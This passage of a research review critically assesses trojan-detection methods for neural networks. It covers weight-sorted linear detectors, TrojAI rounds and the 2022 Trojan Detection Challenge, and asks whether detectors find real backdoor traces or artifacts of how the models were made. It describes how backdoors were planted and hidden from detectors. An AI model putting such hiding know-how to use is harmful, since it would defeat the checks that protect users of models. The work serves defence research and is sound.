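The Round 13 models were unusually mixed, though, even within one architecture. Some detected synthetic traffic signs in street scenes, and others detected objects in aerial photographs. Their triggers could change an object's label, delete its box, move the box or add a new one. Fine-tuning on aerial photographs instead of street scenes probably changes far more weights than any of these trojans does. A classifier trained on 20 trojaned and 20 clean models would therefore have to find a small, inconsistent signal among large, unrelated differences. It might not have scored well even if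 the test models had come from the same distribution as the training models.

### Random starts and pre-trained starts

The clearest evidence about sorting comes from two sets of image models. The Round 11 models all started from public checkpoints, while those in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, did not share a starting checkpoint.

| Source | Architecture | Images | AUC unsorted | AUC sorted |
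|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Five-layer convolutional | MNIST | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Challenge | ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Challenge | ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Challenge | Vision transformer | GTSRB | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Round 11 | MobileNet | Synthetic signs | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Round 11 | ResNet | Synthetic signs | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Round 11 | Vision transformer | Synthetic signs | 0.98 | 0.81 |

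On the MNIST and GTSRB networks, the unsorted detector was close to guessing, and sorting raised its AUC by 0.33 and 0.46 respectively. On Round 11, sorting lowered the AUC for all three architectures, most for the ResNets. These results match the prediction from the argument about positions.

Each kind of Challenge network had 250 labelled examples, half of them trojaned. Huster and colleagues repeatedly held out 10% and averaged the AUCs. With only 25 models in each hold-out set, a useless detector's AUC typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.12. Averaging over several trials reduces this noise, but all the trials draw on the same 250 models. The gains on MNIST and GTSRB are much too large to be noise, but the 0.02 loss on MobileNet could be.

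The near-chance AUCs for unsorted weights on MNIST and GTSRB also suggest that the held-out models did not influence the choice of 1,000 weights. If they had, even useless weights would have seemed to predict the models' labels, and the AUCs would have been well above 0.5.

The drop to 0.80 on the Round 11 ResNets is less certain because it conflicts with the leaderboard, where the sorted detector scored 0.99 on the same round. The three sorted AUCs in the table average 0.85. If the test set contained equal numbers of each architecture, a third of all clean–trojaned pairs would involve two models of the same architecture. Even if the detector ordered every other pair correctly, its overall AUC could not exceed 0.95. The two experiments must therefore have differed, perhaps because the hold-out test left fewer models for training or used a different penalty. On the 216 hidden test models,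 sorting raised the cross-entropy from 0.10 to 0.14 and left the AUC unchanged to two decimal places.

Round 15 gives better evidence that sorting can hurt detection in fine-tuned models. Sorting lowered the AUC on the hidden test from 0.97 to 0.81, although a sorted version that divided by the standard deviation of the whole model instead of each tensor reached 0.95. Without subtracting the checkpoint's weights, sorted weights did slightly better than unsorted ones in Rounds 10, 11 and 15. Sorting seems to hurt detection most when it is applied to the small changes from a checkpoint, whose positions carry much of the information.

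The unsorted detector was also perfect on the CIFAR-100 networks and the Round 14 agents, which does not fit the pattern because neither set had a shared checkpoint. Comparing weights at fixed positions can still work if trojaned and clean networks differ throughout a tensor. If trojaned networks have slightly higher weights across a whole layer, every position carries a little information regardless of neuron order, and 1,000 weak signals can add up to a strong one. A few parameters, such as the bias of each output class, also keep their meaning without alignment. Huster and colleagues do not report which weights their classifier used, so the reason for either result is unclear.

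The Challenge and Round 11 networks differ in their attacks, images and makers as well as their starting weights. A cleaner experiment would plant the same trojans in one architecture trained on one task, starting half the networks from a common checkpoint and half from random weights. Huster and colleagues didn't run that experiment, but they trained a third set of models whose results support the random-start half of the comparison.

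### Changed triggers on Fashion-MNIST

This set contains 400 networks that classify small Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing, all trained from random weights. Some were fully connected networks with three layers, and others were convolutional networks with five. The trojaned networks had either a checkerboard trigger, which changes the image very little in total, or a watermark, which spreads a faint change over many pixels. Unsorted weights again did badly. With sorted weights, 20 training models were enough for an AUC above 0.95 on both architectures, compared with about 50 for most of the Challenge networks.

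Huster and colleagues then trained the detector on one trigger and tested it on the other. They put half the clean networks in the training set and half in the test set.

| Architecture | Trigger in training | Trigger in testing | AUC unsorted | AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Convolutional | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.45 | 0.97 |
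| Fully connected | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Convolutional | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.47 | 0.99 |

These results rule out the possibility that the sorted detector had only learned the traces of one particular pattern.

Only the trigger changed between training and test. The networks shared a dataset, an architecture and a maker, and every group of trojaned networks had an attack success rate that rounded to 100%. Clean and trojaned networks were equally accurate on ordinary images, at 90% for the fully connected ones and 93% for the convolutional ones, so average accuracy can't explain the separation. But both sets of trojaned networks could share a training setting that the clean ones lacked, and a detector could carry that difference over from one trigger to the other as well as it could a real trace of a trojan. Huster and colleagues reasonably call this a test under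 distribution shift, but the shift is much smaller than the one in Round 13.

### How the Challenge organisers made their networks

The Challenge networks have a known difference of this kind. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* that they made the trojans hard to detect by fine-tuning the trojaned networks from the parameters of clean ones, with extra loss terms that kept them similar to clean networks and made them ignore incorrect triggers. The clean networks did not go through this procedure. Huster and colleagues describe all these models as initialised from random weights, which is true of the clean networks but only indirectly true of the trojaned ones.

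A detector could therefore succeed by recognising networks produced by the second procedure. The organisers designed this procedure to hide trojans from existing detectors, and it did so quite well. Neural Cleanse had an AUC of 0.737, and two other established methods had about 0.63. But the procedure's extra loss terms could leave their own traces in the weights.

The winning team, Exness, exploited the difference without sorting. It computed simple summary statistics for each layer, trained simple regressors on them, and reached an overall AUC of 0.9998. For the final round, the organisers made 1,000 new MNIST networks using one of the competitors' best methods for hiding trojans. The baseline that trains a classifier on a network's outputs for chosen inputs fell to chance, but a team from Indiana University Bloomington still reached an AUC of 1.00 by feeding the parameters to a time-series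 classifier, the same general approach Perspecta-IUB used in TrojAI.

Mazeika and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that it may be hard to insert a trojan without leaving a large mark on the parameters, which would help defenders. The results are equally consistent with the hiding procedure having left the mark. If it did, an attacker who used ordinary training might leave a weaker or different one.

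During the competition, a participant also found a loophole in the validation networks for the detection task. In response, the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Addition to the competition rules* banned features that were clearly accidental, such as a counter in batch-normalisation layers that records how many batches the layer has processed in training. The post doesn't identify the loophole, and Huster and colleagues used the training networks rather than the validation ones. Such a ban also has limited effect. If the counters differ because one group of networks trained for longer, the ordinary weights may differ too, and a detector can use those without breaking any rule.

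### Linear separation without a known cause

A high AUC on hidden models shows that a linear rule separates the clean and trojaned models that one team produced. The separation could come from artifacts of how the team generated the models rather than from the trojans.

The perfect score in Round 14 is a good example. *Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that cross a grid to reach a goal while avoiding lava. The trojaned agents walk into the lava when the trigger changes the numbers they receive as input. The study examines 238 agents in two architectures, 119 clean and 119 trojaned. These are very probably the Round 14 training models, because that round also had 238 of them in two architectures, and Ashcraft and several co-authors belonged to TrojAI's test team.

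Clean agents were trained until they reached the goal in 98% of test episodes. Trojaned agents had to meet a similar standard and also walk into the lava in more than 95% of episodes with the trigger, so they could need more training than clean agents that learned the main task equally fast. A fifth of the trojaned agents' training environments contained the trigger.

The trojan itself could also have changed the weights throughout a layer. The trigger multiplied the agent's inputs by 10 to 24, or added 20 to 200 to them, with results above 255 wrapping around to zero. Learning to respond to such large inputs might well shift the first layer's weights as a whole. Either explanation would explain a perfect score without sorting, and the AUC can't distinguish between them.

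In Round 11, NIST also put triggers into the training images of some clean models, without changing the labels, so a detector couldn't succeed merely by recognising that a network had seen coloured polygons or image filters. This makes 0.99 in that round the linear detector's most convincing score, although clean and trojaned models could still differ in how long they took to train.

A direct test would be to reset the 1,000 selected weights of a trojaned Round 11 model to their checkpoint values and measure the attack success rate again. If the trojan stopped working while accuracy on clean images stayed high, the selected weights would include part of its mechanism. If the trojan survived, the weights might still be a side effect of learning it or reflect another difference in training. Huster and colleagues report no such experiment.
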